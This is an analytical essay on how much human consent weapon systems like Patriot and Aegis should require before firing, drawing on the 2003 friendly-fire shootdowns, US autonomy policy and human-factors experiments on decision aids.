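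The argument fits the Safeguard missile defence system best. The United States briefly deployed Safeguard, its first operational system against ballistic missiles, in the 1970s. It was designed to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, and once people had given permission to start, the computer mostly controlled the battle. If one warhead would kill 100,000 people and the aircraft at risk carried 200, the formula would favour firing unless p were above 99.8%. Here p was presumably very low, since airliners and fighters don't fly at the edge of space. Hawley considers near-autonomous operation reasonable for that mission, in which the tolerance for risk was very high.

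An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the company had adapted the logic of automatic mode from Safeguard. But Patriot works at lower altitudes, where it shares the air with friendly aircraft and tracks are more ambiguous, and the missiles it faces usually do far less damage than a nuclear warhead. Hawley's early studies supported the view that automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft, and when the Army first fielded Patriot, it issued guidance against using the mode. The Army's confidence grew after 1991, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft.

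Limiting automatic mode to ballistic missiles is a sensible compromise, but it depends on the computer identifying them correctly, and one of the 2003 shootdowns began with a false missile track.

### What governments and commanders favour now

American policy accepts the case for automated firing within limits. Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. The directive exempts operator-supervised systems that defend staffed bases, ships or vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks". These are the two situations described above, in which the operator has too little time for one target or too many targets for the time available. The exemption covers only materiel targets, meaning objects and not people as such. Exempt systems must still meet the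 general requirements for realistic testing and for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

Officials have sometimes believed the rules were stricter than they were. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on requirements in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that existing policy required a human to authorise the engagement. The think tank CSIS said he was wrong in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*.

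In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered sweeping changes to the previous administration's limits on military AI, as Freedberg (2026) reported in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. A looser directive would not by itself put more systems into automatic mode, because armed forces often keep more human control than the technology needs. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius attack drone, which can carry out a whole mission alone, though an operator reportedly still makes the final decision to strike.

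The pressure to automate comes increasingly from drones. At an event in Latvia in 2026, NATO showed its plans for networked targeting and much wider use of robots. The headline of Cazalet (2026), *Destroying 9 million drones a year*, indicates the scale, which averages about 17 drones a minute. Many crews would share that load, but attackers can concentrate their drones on one place within a single hour.

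By October 2026 Ukraine had 12 automated turrets in place, with cameras to spot Russian drones and AI-controlled machine guns to shoot them down, according to CNA's *Ukraine says using AI robot guns to shoot down new Russian drones* (2026). Anatoliy Khrapchynskyi, a Ukrainian air force reserve officer, told NV, in *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026), that the turrets hit jet-powered drones on their final approach. Automatic detection and aiming don't amount to management by exception if an operator still has to approve each burst. But a jet drone's final approach leaves very little time for approval, and it happens in a small volume of air around the target. It is much easier to keep friendly aircraft out of that space than out of the whole area that a Patriot radar covers.

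## The case for requiring the operator's consent to each engagement

Supporters of management by consent want the system to fire only after a person approves the shot. If the crew is unsure about a track, the system does not fire, and most tracks over a modern battlefield are friendly. The main evidence comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. The F/A-18 is the better example, because the crew that shot down the Tornado had time to look at the track and fired anyway.

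### The Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem, an air base in Kuwait. The rear aircraft, ZG710, carried a pilot and a navigator. Its transponder had passed a check before take-off but was no longer working. The British inquiry concluded that the most likely cause was a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit (Ministry of Defence, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, 2004).

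A Patriot battery was watching for ballistic missiles when the Tornado ZG710 began its descent. The computer compared the new track with its criteria for anti-radiation missiles. These criteria were very broad because the programmers had based them on the many such missiles in use worldwide, not on the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado met the criteria, and the crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.

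The battery sent an encrypted query to the aircraft's transponder and got no reply. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery's equipment didn't have it loaded. The crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked the wider air picture and could reach the battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

The crew had about one minute to decide. The rules of engagement let them fire at an anti-radiation missile in self-defence, and they launched an interceptor. It hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet and killed both men aboard. US Central Command, which ran the war, also found that the crew had followed the rules and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

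A consent rule probably would not have saved this aircraft. Hawley blames the Army's use of automatic mode for both shootdowns, but in the British account the crew queried the track, considered it and launched the missile themselves, which is consent or something very close to it. They approved a bad shot because everything they could see came from the same computer or agreed with it.

The case is better evidence for waiting. The Ministry of Defence concluded that if the crew had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the track when the Tornado's flight path changed. A crew that normally holds fire gives the computer time to make such corrections, but this crew had been trained to engage early. Waiting was also risky, because a real anti-radiation missile would have been heading for the battery's own radar.

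### The F/A-18

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted an extra check before it fired again. According to Hawley, they left the system in automatic mode but had the batteries put their launchers on standby. The system could still follow and classify tracks, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. This improvised way of requiring consent failed within two weeks.

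On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*. In Hawley's account, the engagement went as follows:

1. Electromagnetic interference between radars produced a track that looked like a ballistic missile. No such missile existed.
2. The tactical director at the battalion gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted the batteries to prepare, and did not mean them to fire yet.
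3. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The director either didn't know this or forgot it under pressure.
4. The first launcher to become ready fired automatically.
5. As the interceptor neared the place where the missile should have been, it turned on its own seeker. The seeker found White's aircraft, and White was killed.

Central Command's investigators described the director's part differently. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported their conclusion that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the aircraft for an Iraqi missile. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes them as writing that the command centre's staff "had to quickly launch a countermissile".

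Whether a consent requirement would have prevented the shot depends on what the director intended. If he only wanted the launchers prepared, a separate request for approval would have stopped a shot that nobody had chosen to take, but if he already believed a missile was coming and meant to fire at it, he might have approved the request seconds later. Hawley worked on the Army's follow-up for years, and his account explains the order better, but even in his version the crews believed a missile was coming, and a request for consent would have given them one more chance to question that belief.

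Requiring consent would also have made it clearer who was responsible. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not stopped the engagement after the launch. Hawley considers this unfair and a case of hindsight bias, and he doubts that the launch crew knew they had fired at an aircraft. Under management by consent, an officer would be judged on whether he had good grounds for approving the shot, which is fairer than blaming him for failing to interrupt something he never decided to do, as can happen under management by exception.

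### Two engagements out of eleven

American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements during the invasion, according to Hawley's 2007 report for the Army Research Laboratory. Nine were against ballistic missiles. The other two were against friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew. The Army considered this 18% error rate unacceptable.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged that Patriot succeeded in eight of its nine engagements against missiles and probably in the ninth. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. The board also noted that up to 60 American and allied fire units were watching some 41,000 friendly sorties. Patriot radars may therefore have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare fault could lead to a shootdown.

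The 18% does not show that Patriot should have held its fire in general. The two aircraft carried three people, an average of 1.5 each. By the formula in the previous section, firing at all 11 tracks was better than firing at none if each missile would have killed more than a third of a person on average. Supporters of consent need a different comparison, because they want officers to refuse the two shots at aircraft and approve the nine at missiles.

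Suppose officers would have refused a fraction q of the shots at friendly aircraft, while the extra step would have let through a fraction r of the real missiles. If each missile would have killed M people and every interceptor hits its target, consent saves more lives than it costs when

3q > 9rM

If officers would have caught half of the errors (q = 0.5) and each missile would have killed five people, r has to be below one in 30. That is hard for a crew with ten seconds to decide but easy for one with several minutes. Requiring consent helps only if officers can tell a bad track from a good one, since with q = 0 it only causes delay.

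The formula leaves out the effects of near misses. A few days after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, according to SpaceNews. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy system and fired on it. Air forces that don't trust their own side's missiles may also fly less direct routes or avoid areas where troops need them. Commanders who consider these effects might accept a higher r than the formula allows.

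### An all-or-nothing mode

Hawley's main criticism of Patriot's automatic mode is that it was "mostly an all-or-none operating mode". It had few of what he calls "decision leverage points", places where operators can influence an engagement under way. Operators could stop a shot or abort an interceptor in flight, but by then the computer had already completed most of the engagement process without their input.

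A system with more of these points might let an officer put one doubtful track on hold while the system dealt with the others, or require approval only for tracks in a corridor that friendly aircraft use. Without such options, a crew that was uneasy about one track had to either supervise an almost fully automatic process or give up automatic mode altogether.

The standby order was an attempt to decide when the system could fire by using a control meant for another purpose. Returning a launcher to ready status normally means preparing it. But with the system in automatic mode and a missile track on the display, the director could not order the launcher back to ready status without also permitting it to fire.

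The Army later separated readying the launchers from firing them. *Not by widgets alone* (Hawley, Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a feature called Weapon Safe that requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. It prevents automatic firing, as standby did, but without standby's drawbacks. Hawley calls it a step back from fully automated engagement. If the batteries had had it on 2 April 2003, the director could have brought every launcher to ready without firing anything.

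A Defense Science Board task force on Patriot, which worked from August 2003 to June 2004, reached a similar view of the problem. Its full report is classified, but in an extract included in Hawley's 2007 report, the task force advised that Patriot "should migrate to more of a 'man-in-the-loop' philosophy" instead of a fully automated one. It wanted operators to understand and control the engagement process, and to train on confusing scenarios that contain surprises.

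The Defense Science Board explained in its public summary that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for Iraq, where nearly all the air traffic was friendly. The board expected later wars to be even harder, with crews fighting missiles and aircraft at the same time.

Supporters of consent often cite the public summary's call for "more operator oversight and control of major system actions", but this could mean approval of every shot or just better ways to intervene. The board also blamed two problems that a consent rule would not fix. The transponder system "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and air defence units did not share their data well enough, so a battery could be "very much alone", as the one that shot down the Tornado was.

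### What American policy requires

No general rule in US defence policy requires a person to approve each engagement. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Just Security, this does not mean constant control of a weapon. The people who authorise and operate it must follow the law of war, safety rules and military doctrine. In 2016 the US mission to the United Nations defended the vagueness of the phrase, arguing that the right amount of judgment depends on the circumstances.

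Both of Patriot's modes can meet this standard. In semi-automatic mode, an operator judges each track. In automatic mode, a commander judges whether conditions suit the mode, and a crew supervises. The two sides disagree about whether that was an "appropriate" level of judgment in the crowded skies of 2003, and the directive's wording doesn't settle it.

The wording may also change, because the White House ordered an update in June 2026. The update was due by September and was still pending when Just Security discussed it in late July.

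Congress has been considering a more detailed standard. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence policy bill, which would put the phrase about human judgment into law and spell out some of what it involves. As described in Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), systems would have to:

- allow human operators to supervise them
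- include ways to intervene or end an engagement
- have a fail-safe that permits manual control
- give the people in control enough data to monitor them
- keep records of how they selected targets.

This is still a standard for management by exception. Patriot's automatic mode already lets its crew veto or abort an engagement, so it would meet at least the requirement for intervention. But the draft would help supporters of consent by creating a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Reports of Patriot's close calls in 1991 remained anecdotal, and the Army went to war again in 2003 without having dealt with the problem.

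An older law, from 1987, comes closer to requiring consent. It allows ballistic missile defences to use lethal fire only "by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". Bode and Watts (2021) cite it in *Meaning-less Human Control*, apply it to Patriot, and complain that nobody has ever defined an affirmative human decision. Selecting automatic mode in the morning could count as one. Hawley makes the same complaint about the military's requirement for "positive human control". In his experience, officials considered it met even if it meant "not much more than having a warm body at the system's control station".

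### When there is no time to ask

After the second shootdown, the Air Force demanded that Patriot batteries get its permission for every shot, the strictest consent rule of the war. That permission would often have come too late against a ballistic missile, and opponents of requiring consent can point to this.

A supporter of consent can reply that the fault lay in where the Air Force put the decision. An officer in the shelter can approve a shot without calling anyone. In the invented example of a missile that leaves ten seconds for thought, communications took 20 seconds, so an officer who didn't need permission would have 30 seconds to think. In the harder version, where the crew ran out of time before it could begin to think, the officer would have ten.

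But the officer then decides with less outside information, and the crew that fired on the Tornado already had too little. The reply works only if the battery receives the wider air picture continuously, before any suspicious track appears. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, told SpaceNews in 2005 that commanders should tell Patriot crews which aircraft were likely to fly over them. He also thought operators could have more say in the decision without slowing it much.

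Others worried about overcorrecting. Baker Spring of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, told SpaceNews that Patriot had probably saved hundreds of lives in the war. He hoped the shootdowns would not lead to changes that slowed future operations.

The reply is convincing for aircraft and for many anti-radiation missiles. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, and a better-informed officer could have used it well. The reply is weaker for ballistic missiles, especially when several arrive together. This is a problem for supporters of consent, because the F/A-18 was shot down when the system engaged a false track that the computer had classified as a ballistic missile. A rule that required consent for aircraft but let the system fire automatically at ballistic missiles would not have protected the pilot, White.

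To cover that case, supporters have to require consent for ballistic missiles too, and accept that some real ones will get through. Whether this is worthwhile depends on r and M in the formula above, and neither has a reliable public estimate.

### When approval is a formality

An operator can also press the button without deciding anything. Bode and Watts, who study international security, argue that this has already happened across much of air defence. In their view, human control has become "meaningless" in some situations because the systems are too fast and complex for operators to deliberate, and because decades of small upgrades have left operators with less to decide.

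They based this on studies of four sets of shootdowns and a catalogue of 28 air defence systems, which at least 60 states in total have operated. For each system, they collected public information about which functions were automated and how upgrades had changed them. They also recorded how quickly the system could respond and how many targets it could handle at once, as rough indicators of how much room was left for human judgment. Several short-range systems reportedly take about six seconds to engage a target after detecting it. Russia's long-range S-400 takes nine or ten, and can reportedly engage up to 36 targets simultaneously.

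The four case studies cover the 2003 Patriot shootdowns and the shootdowns of three airliners: Iran Air Flight 655 by the *Vincennes*, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran in 2020. Bode and Watts found recurring problems in these cases. Operators trusted the system too much or didn't know its weaknesses, had a poor picture of the situation, and had too little time.

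Flight 752 is the most troubling of these cases for supporters of consent. It isn't certain which mode the Iranian crew was using, but Bode and Watts think manual mode more likely, because Iran said the crew had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile. Airliners and cruise missiles fly so differently that software would have been unlikely to confuse them. If Bode and Watts are right, a person chose to fire at the airliner, and requiring human approval did not protect it.

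The catalogue is weaker evidence than the case studies. Bode and Watts relied on manufacturers' publicity, government factsheets, press reports and similar sources, and they describe their entries as indicative. They usually could not see the rules of engagement, which determine whether a crew may use an automatic function. Response time is also an imperfect measure of human control, because a crew may have several minutes to consider a distant aircraft even if the system needs only six seconds to act in automatic mode.

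The case studies are biased towards failure because they cover only disasters. When an officer rejects a bad recommendation, no disaster follows and there is usually no public report. They can therefore show that human approval sometimes fails, but not how often it works.

Much of the criticism also concerns operators who only supervise. Bode and Watts see the greatest problems where the machine acts unless somebody stops it, and a supporter of consent can agree with nearly all of that. But they also warn that operators have trouble checking the system's recommendations in semi-automatic mode. To make human control real, they want international law to require that operators understand how the system selects targets and where it goes wrong, understand the situation around them, and can question what the machine recommends.

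Supporters of consent can answer the objection by pointing out that a designer or commander can do something about each of these conditions. The crew that shot down the Tornado lacked working communications and a transponder code, and their training had not taught them to recognise false alarms. Supplying these would not have guaranteed a better decision, but it would have given the officer a reason to hesitate. Consent adds no safeguard if a crew approves every false track, so commanders could also test crews by putting false tracks into exercises without warning, as the Defense Science Board's advice on training would allow, and counting how many they refuse.

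Even then, a consent rule can prevent accidental firing, though it may do little to prevent mistaken judgment. An operator doesn't need to think carefully to avoid approving a shot that nobody wants, and if Hawley is right about the tactical director's order, a moment's pause would have been enough to save White.

The danger is that governments will treat an operator's press of a button as proof of human control. In 2014 Lord Astor of Hever told the British Parliament that a human authorised every release of weapons in UK operations, even with Phalanx, an automatic gun that defends ships and bases at very short range. He did not explain whether this meant approving each burst or allowing the gun to fire at whatever came next. If the operator only allows the gun to fire, he or she is responsible for shots without having had a chance to judge them. Bode and Watts object to this, writing that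 individual operators, at the bottom of the chain of command, often take the blame for faults in how others designed and ran the system.

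## The case for automating the assessment but not the choice

Because approval can become a formality, some researchers would divide the work earlier, with the machine gathering and analysing the information and the operator working out what to do.

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, argue for this division in military command systems generally. They would automate information gathering and analysis to a very high level if necessary, but keep automated decision-making at a moderate level unless the software is perfectly reliable, which it rarely is. Where lives are at stake, they want the operator to make the decision and take part in the steps that lead to it.

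The argument is that an operator who receives only facts still has to judge what each course of action is worth, so a wrong fact does limited damage. An operator who sees a recommendation may stop making that judgement and stop looking for options the machine left out. The recommendation can also hide the data behind it. The time savings are meant to come from the earlier stages, because the machine combines reports a crew would otherwise have to fetch one by one.

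Real systems don't always divide the work this way. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo give the example of THAAD, an American system for intercepting ballistic missiles. They rate its automation as relatively high for gathering information, analysing it and selecting a decision, and low only for carrying out the decision, where the operator controls the launch.

### When the advice is wrong

Experimenters test the idea by giving people an aid that is usually right and seeing how they perform when it is wrong. Crocoll and Coury did this in 1990 with an air defence task in which people identified aircraft and decided whether to engage them. The aid supplied status information about the target, a recommendation about its identity, or both. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo report that the aid's errors harmed performance more when it gave a recommendation than when it gave only status information.

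Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman extended the comparison in 2007 with a simulated land battle. Operators used a map of enemy and friendly units to pick the most dangerous enemy unit and a friendly unit to fight it. One aid listed possible pairings with facts such as the distance between the units, and left the decision to the operator. The other three aids gave advice by ranking all the pairings, showing the best three, or showing only the best one. The advice was right 80% of the time in some conditions and 60% in others.

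Correct advice made decisions more accurate, and showing the single best choice helped most. Correct advice also made decisions faster, which air defence crews need. But when the advice was wrong, accuracy fell steeply with all three advisory aids, and it did not fall with the plain list. It fell more when the aid was right 80% of the time than when it was right 60%, presumably because people had fewer reasons to doubt the aid.

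The ranked list showed every option and left people free to pick any of them, but it still misled them. This is awkward for air defence because threat evaluation software also ranks tracks, and designers usually count that as analysis. In this experiment a ranking counted as advice about the decision, so a battery that wanted to automate only the assessment might have to show threat values without sorting the tracks by them.

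The results don't prove that a plain list is better overall. Let r be the aid's reliability, g the accuracy that a recommendation adds over a plain list when the aid is right, and h the accuracy that it costs when the aid is wrong. The recommendation gives more correct decisions on average when

r × g > (1 − r) × h

At 80% reliability, the recommendation is better than the plain list unless h is more than four times g. The case for the list is stronger when wrong decisions do much more harm than right ones do good, as when the aid recommends firing at a friendly aircraft.

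People may also do worse with an aid than without one if its reliability is below 70–75%, according to earlier work cited in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*. The 60% condition was well below that range.

Wickens describes a comparison in which the assessment aid was wrong. Participants steered a simulated robotic arm by hand, with a guidance line on the display, or with an autopilot that followed the line. After six runs without a fault, the line led into a table. The autopilot had given the best results until then but gave the worst when the line failed. The line alone had improved on manual control, and its failure did little harm. A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues also places the start of the harm at the step from automating analysis to automating the choice of action.

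### Results on the other side

The 30 university students who tested Endsley and Kaber's ten-level scale understood the situation less well when they made the selection themselves, the opposite of what we would expect if choosing kept people thinking about the situation.

The students in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) had to eliminate as many coloured boxes as they could before the boxes, which varied in size and speed, reached the centre of a display. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation failed three times and the student took over for a minute. In the other two, the experimenters froze the display three times and asked the student what was happening.

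*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports that the students understood the state of the task better, and had a lower workload, at the levels where the machine made the selection or shared in it. Kaber and Endsley suggest that selecting, on top of monitoring and planning, left the students less time to look at the targets. An officer with 15 tracks on the display might have the same problem.

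A supporter can answer that the boxes were not ambiguous, since their colour and size were plain to see and none of them could be a misidentified airliner. Choosing may help people interpret doubtful signs but burden them when the signs are clear. This is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't test it.

Performance was also worse when person and machine both proposed options than when either did so alone. The students dealt with the most boxes when they planned by themselves and the machine helped only to carry out the plan. The results weren't uniform, though. The fewest boxes slipped through at levels 7 and 8, and person and machine share the planning at level 8 in the 1997 version of the scale. The finding is still a reason to be wary of a compromise in which the computer suggests a few responses and the officer is expected to think of others. This matters less for a single track, where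 the options are few (fire, hold or ask), than for dividing interceptors among many tracks.

Perry, Segall and Kaber (2005), in *Measurement of Situation Awareness Effects of Adaptive Automation of Air Traffic Control*, found that the effect of automating assessment depended on which part was automated. Eight people directed simulated aircraft with automation that helped at one stage at a time and came on when their workload rose. The aid for gathering information showed each aircraft's route and destination for two seconds as a scan line passed over it, and people perceived the traffic best with this aid. The aid for analysis put data on all the aircraft into a table and marked conflicts. With the table, people cleared fewer aircraft to land than with any other aid and did worse on a second task that measured workload.

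The table still led to fewer conflicts than an aid that recommended solutions. Once the help was switched off, people cleared more aircraft if they had just had help with gathering or analysing information than if they had had help with deciding or acting. The sample was very small, at eight people, but the table is a good example of analysis that takes time, because the operator had to read it as well as watch the radar.

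### Dividing the work by aircraft

The US Army paid for an experiment on this problem just as Patriot was entering service. In *Human and Computer Task Allocation in Air Defense Systems* (Chinnis, Cohen and Bresnick, 1985), 24 people with no air defence training decided whether approaching aircraft were friendly or hostile, earning six cents for each correct answer. The computer used four cues, such as altitude and whether the aircraft kept to a safe corridor, each of which was right 60% of the time. A fifth cue, the aircraft's position to the left or right, was right 76% of the time, but the computer didn't use it and the participants had to discover its value for themselves.

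Participants worked under three conditions. In the manual condition, they identified every aircraft themselves. In the override condition, the computer labelled every aircraft and they could reverse the label. In the screening condition, the computer labelled an aircraft only if at least three of its four cues agreed, and marked the others as unknown. Chinnis and colleagues then looked at the aircraft for which the computer's cues split two against two. For these, it was best to follow the fifth cue, and the table shows how often participants did so.

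| Aircraft on the screen | Manual | Override | Screening | Computer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 74.6% | 71.7% | 72.2% | 50.0% |
| 15 | 61.3% | 64.5% | 70.9% | 50.0% |

With six aircraft, the three arrangements did about equally well. With 15, only screening kept its accuracy. There is strong statistical evidence that it did better than manual work, but only suggestive evidence that it did better than override. The differences are also smaller when measured as the share of aircraft correctly identified, about 61% for screening and 56% for manual work, because even the fifth cue was often wrong.

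Screening may have worked because it gave people about as much time for each doubtful aircraft in heavy traffic as they had for every aircraft in light traffic. At the heavier load a new aircraft appeared every four seconds, but only about 35% of them had split cues, so a doubtful one came up roughly every 12 seconds. At the lighter load a new aircraft appeared every 11 seconds.

In the override condition, the computer labelled the split cases at random, and those labels looked just like the others. Leaving the split cases blank and labelling only the clearer ones also raised the expected accuracy of the labels from about 65% to 73%, based on the probabilities in the design.

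This evidence strongly supports automating the analysis, but gives weaker support for leaving every choice to a person. Under screening, the system destroyed an aircraft labelled hostile unless the participant reversed the label. Participants concentrated on the cases where the computer had no answer. They also learned immediately whether each decision had been right, which real crews often do not.

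### Showing the machine's reasons

Screening shows the operator which aircraft are doubtful but not why. A transparent display also shows the reasons, and can show how uncertain the system is. If that works, operators could keep the speed of automated analysis and still notice when it goes wrong.

Wickens reports a promising test with 48 people who had air traffic control experience. An aid recommended ways to keep aircraft apart, and after several blocks of perfect advice it directed one aircraft into the path of another. Half of the participants also had a display that showed the aircraft's altitudes as a picture, which the normal radar view doesn't do. This group coped much better with the first failure and did slightly better in routine work.

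That result also weakens the case for withholding recommendations, because the aid still recommended actions and showing people the relevant data removed much of the harm. The experiment had no group with a faulty assessment aid, so it can't show whether a transparent recommendation is better or worse than an assessment alone.

Transparency can take time, though. Fighter pilots tested three displays for classifying targets: a text description, the text with an automatic suggestion, and the text and suggestion with a graph of sensor values and their uncertainty. They made the most correct classifications with the fullest display, but reported a slightly higher workload. They were slower with either display that included the suggestion than with the text alone, perhaps because they had the suggestion to check as well.

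The effect of transparency on workload varies. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, a thesis on ships that avoid collisions automatically, tested 34 navigators and found that transparency affected their situation awareness and performance but not their mental workload. Showing operators too little information does not work well either. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, an experiment on choosing uncrewed vehicles for missions, left out the least transparent display because it had consistently given poor results in earlier work.

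In a saturation attack, if reading an explanation adds five seconds per target, the officer in the earlier example can approve only 2.4 targets a minute instead of three. To limit the delay, the system could show a short explanation first and let the operator open the rest, as *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for designing explanation interfaces in operational contexts* proposes for air traffic controllers. But an officer who already agrees with a wrong label has little reason to open the rest. Wickens points out that designers can also provide transparency in training, where it doesn't slow the engagement.

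### Whether the label settles the choice

The strongest objection to automating only the assessment is that, in air defence, the assessment largely determines the decision. Once the display shows an anti-radiation missile heading for the battery, the officer can hardly do anything except fire. The crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 made the choice themselves, but it followed almost directly from the symbol on the screen. Chinnis and colleagues anticipated this problem in 1985. They described how Patriot could label each aircraft by adding up weighted scores for factors such as speed, altitude and its transponder reply. The officer could change the weights or overrule the label, but was "not likely to do so in most cases".

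Their own experiment illustrates that a bare label doesn't show how strong the evidence is. Friendly and hostile aircraft were equally common, so the odds that an aircraft was hostile started at 1 to 1. Each of the computer's cues was right 60% of the time, so a cue that pointed to "hostile" multiplied those odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The fifth cue changed the odds by a factor of 0.76/0.24, or about 3.2.

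Suppose the computer labels an aircraft hostile and the fifth cue points to friendly. If all four of the computer's cues pointed to hostile, the odds that the aircraft is hostile are 1.5⁴/3.2, or about 1.6 to 1, so the label is probably right. If three pointed to hostile and one to friendly, the friendly cue cancels one of the hostile ones and the odds are 1.5²/3.2, or about 0.7 to 1, so the aircraft is probably friendly. The best choice differs between the two cases, but an officer who sees only the label cannot tell them apart.

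For about a fifth of all aircraft, the computer's cues split three to one and the fifth cue contradicted the majority. The computer's label was wrong in 58% of these cases, but screening did not mark them as doubtful. The published comparison covers only aircraft with evenly split cues, so it doesn't show how often people caught these more dangerous errors.

The objection therefore holds for a display that gives only a label. But an officer who can see how the computer produced the label, and who has information the computer lacks, still has a real decision to make.

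### A display with the evidence on both sides

Liebhaber and Feher, in *Air Threat Assessment*, studied how US Navy crews judge air threats and drew up guidelines for a display to support them. One way to apply the idea to a doubtful label is to list the evidence for it, the evidence against it and what is missing. For the Tornado, an invented display of this kind might have looked like this:

| Evidence | Points to | Source |
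|---|---|---|
| Flight path fits the broad criteria for an anti-radiation missile | Missile, weakly | Battery's radar |
| No reply to the encrypted query | Missile, weakly | Battery's transponder equipment |
| Descending towards a friendly air base | Friendly aircraft | Battery's radar and map |
| Unencrypted query | Not known: code not loaded | None |
| Other units' reports of friendly flights | Not known: no data link | None |

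The last two rows matter most because they would have shown the crew that two of the best checks had never taken place. The column of sources guards against the related mistake of counting speed, course and descent as three separate signs when they all come from one radar track.

The table gives no overall probability. Multiplying odds, as in the 1985 experiment, works only if the cues are independent and someone has measured how reliable they are. Neither condition is likely to hold for rare events in a war, and a precise percentage would give the crew more confidence than the data justify.

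An explanation can also persuade an officer to abandon a correct judgement. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses a method that could detect this. Participants judge a possible attack on a drone before and after they see the AI's output, and the researchers separate good changes of mind from bad ones. Suppose an officer's first judgement conflicts with the AI's label on 100 tracks, and the label is right on 60 of them. If he switches to the label on 48 of those 60, he accepts good advice 80% of the time. If he keeps his own view on only 10 of the other 40, he rejects bad advice 25% of the time. A display that raises the first figure and lowers the second makes him more likely to follow the label whether it is right or wrong.

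Checking a machine's statements quickly also takes practice. In *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters*, Hurault, Jarry and colleagues (2026) had 40 military aircrew fly a low-level route in a simulator. Every 90 seconds they had up to ten seconds to say whether a statement about a target's position matched a picture. At first they took nearly eight seconds on average and were wrong about half the time, which is no better than guessing. After 45 minutes of practice, one group's error rate fell from 48% to 25% and its average time fell to six seconds. A group without the practice improved less, to an error rate of 43% and an average time of seven seconds.

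Reading a row of evidence may be easier than that spatial task, and a Patriot crew doesn't have to fly an aircraft at the same time. Even so, a five-row table suits a decision like the one in the Tornado case, where the crew had a minute. When a ballistic missile leaves only ten seconds, the display would have to show just the most useful reason for doubt, such as that no other radar has detected the track.

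## The case for changing the level with the threat

Some designers who favour requiring consent would drop it when almost no time is left, and many who accept automatic fire would limit it to ballistic missiles. Others start from these exceptions and argue that a crew should have several levels of automation, each for the threats it suits.

The lone aircraft leaves the crew 210 seconds to think, while the four missiles leave 2.5 seconds each. A battery could face both on the same day, and neither semi-automatic nor automatic mode suits both. In semi-automatic mode, the crew has time to ask the battalion about the aircraft but can't approve four shots in time. Automatic mode deals with the missiles, but the system may also fire at the aircraft while the crew is still on the radio.

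In *adaptive automation*, the level of automation changes during operation, and either the machine or the operator can start the change. A crew can also set rules beforehand that assign a level to each type of threat and each area. These arrangements differ in who decides, what prompts the change and how the crew learns of it.

### Rules set before the battle

The US Navy's Aegis system combines radars, computers and missiles, and works largely by rules set in advance. About 90 American cruisers and destroyers carried it when Rear Admiral Tom Druggan, who ran its missile defence programme, described it around 2021 in CSIS's *Maritime Security Dialogue*. The Navy developed it to protect aircraft carriers from large raids of Soviet anti-ship missiles, and a short reaction time was one of the original requirements.

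The Navy calls the rules *doctrine*. An engagement under them goes roughly as follows:

1. The crew sets the rules ahead of time. Each rule has conditions, such as a track's position, speed, course and transponder reply, and an action for the system to take when a track meets them.
2. The crew chooses how far the system may go by itself, from manual to fully automatic.
3. A watch-stander sets the "fire integrity switch" to firing or non-firing. At non-firing, the system can't launch, whatever the rules allow.
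4. When a track meets a rule's conditions, the system takes the action. If the action is to fire, a person can still halt the engagement.

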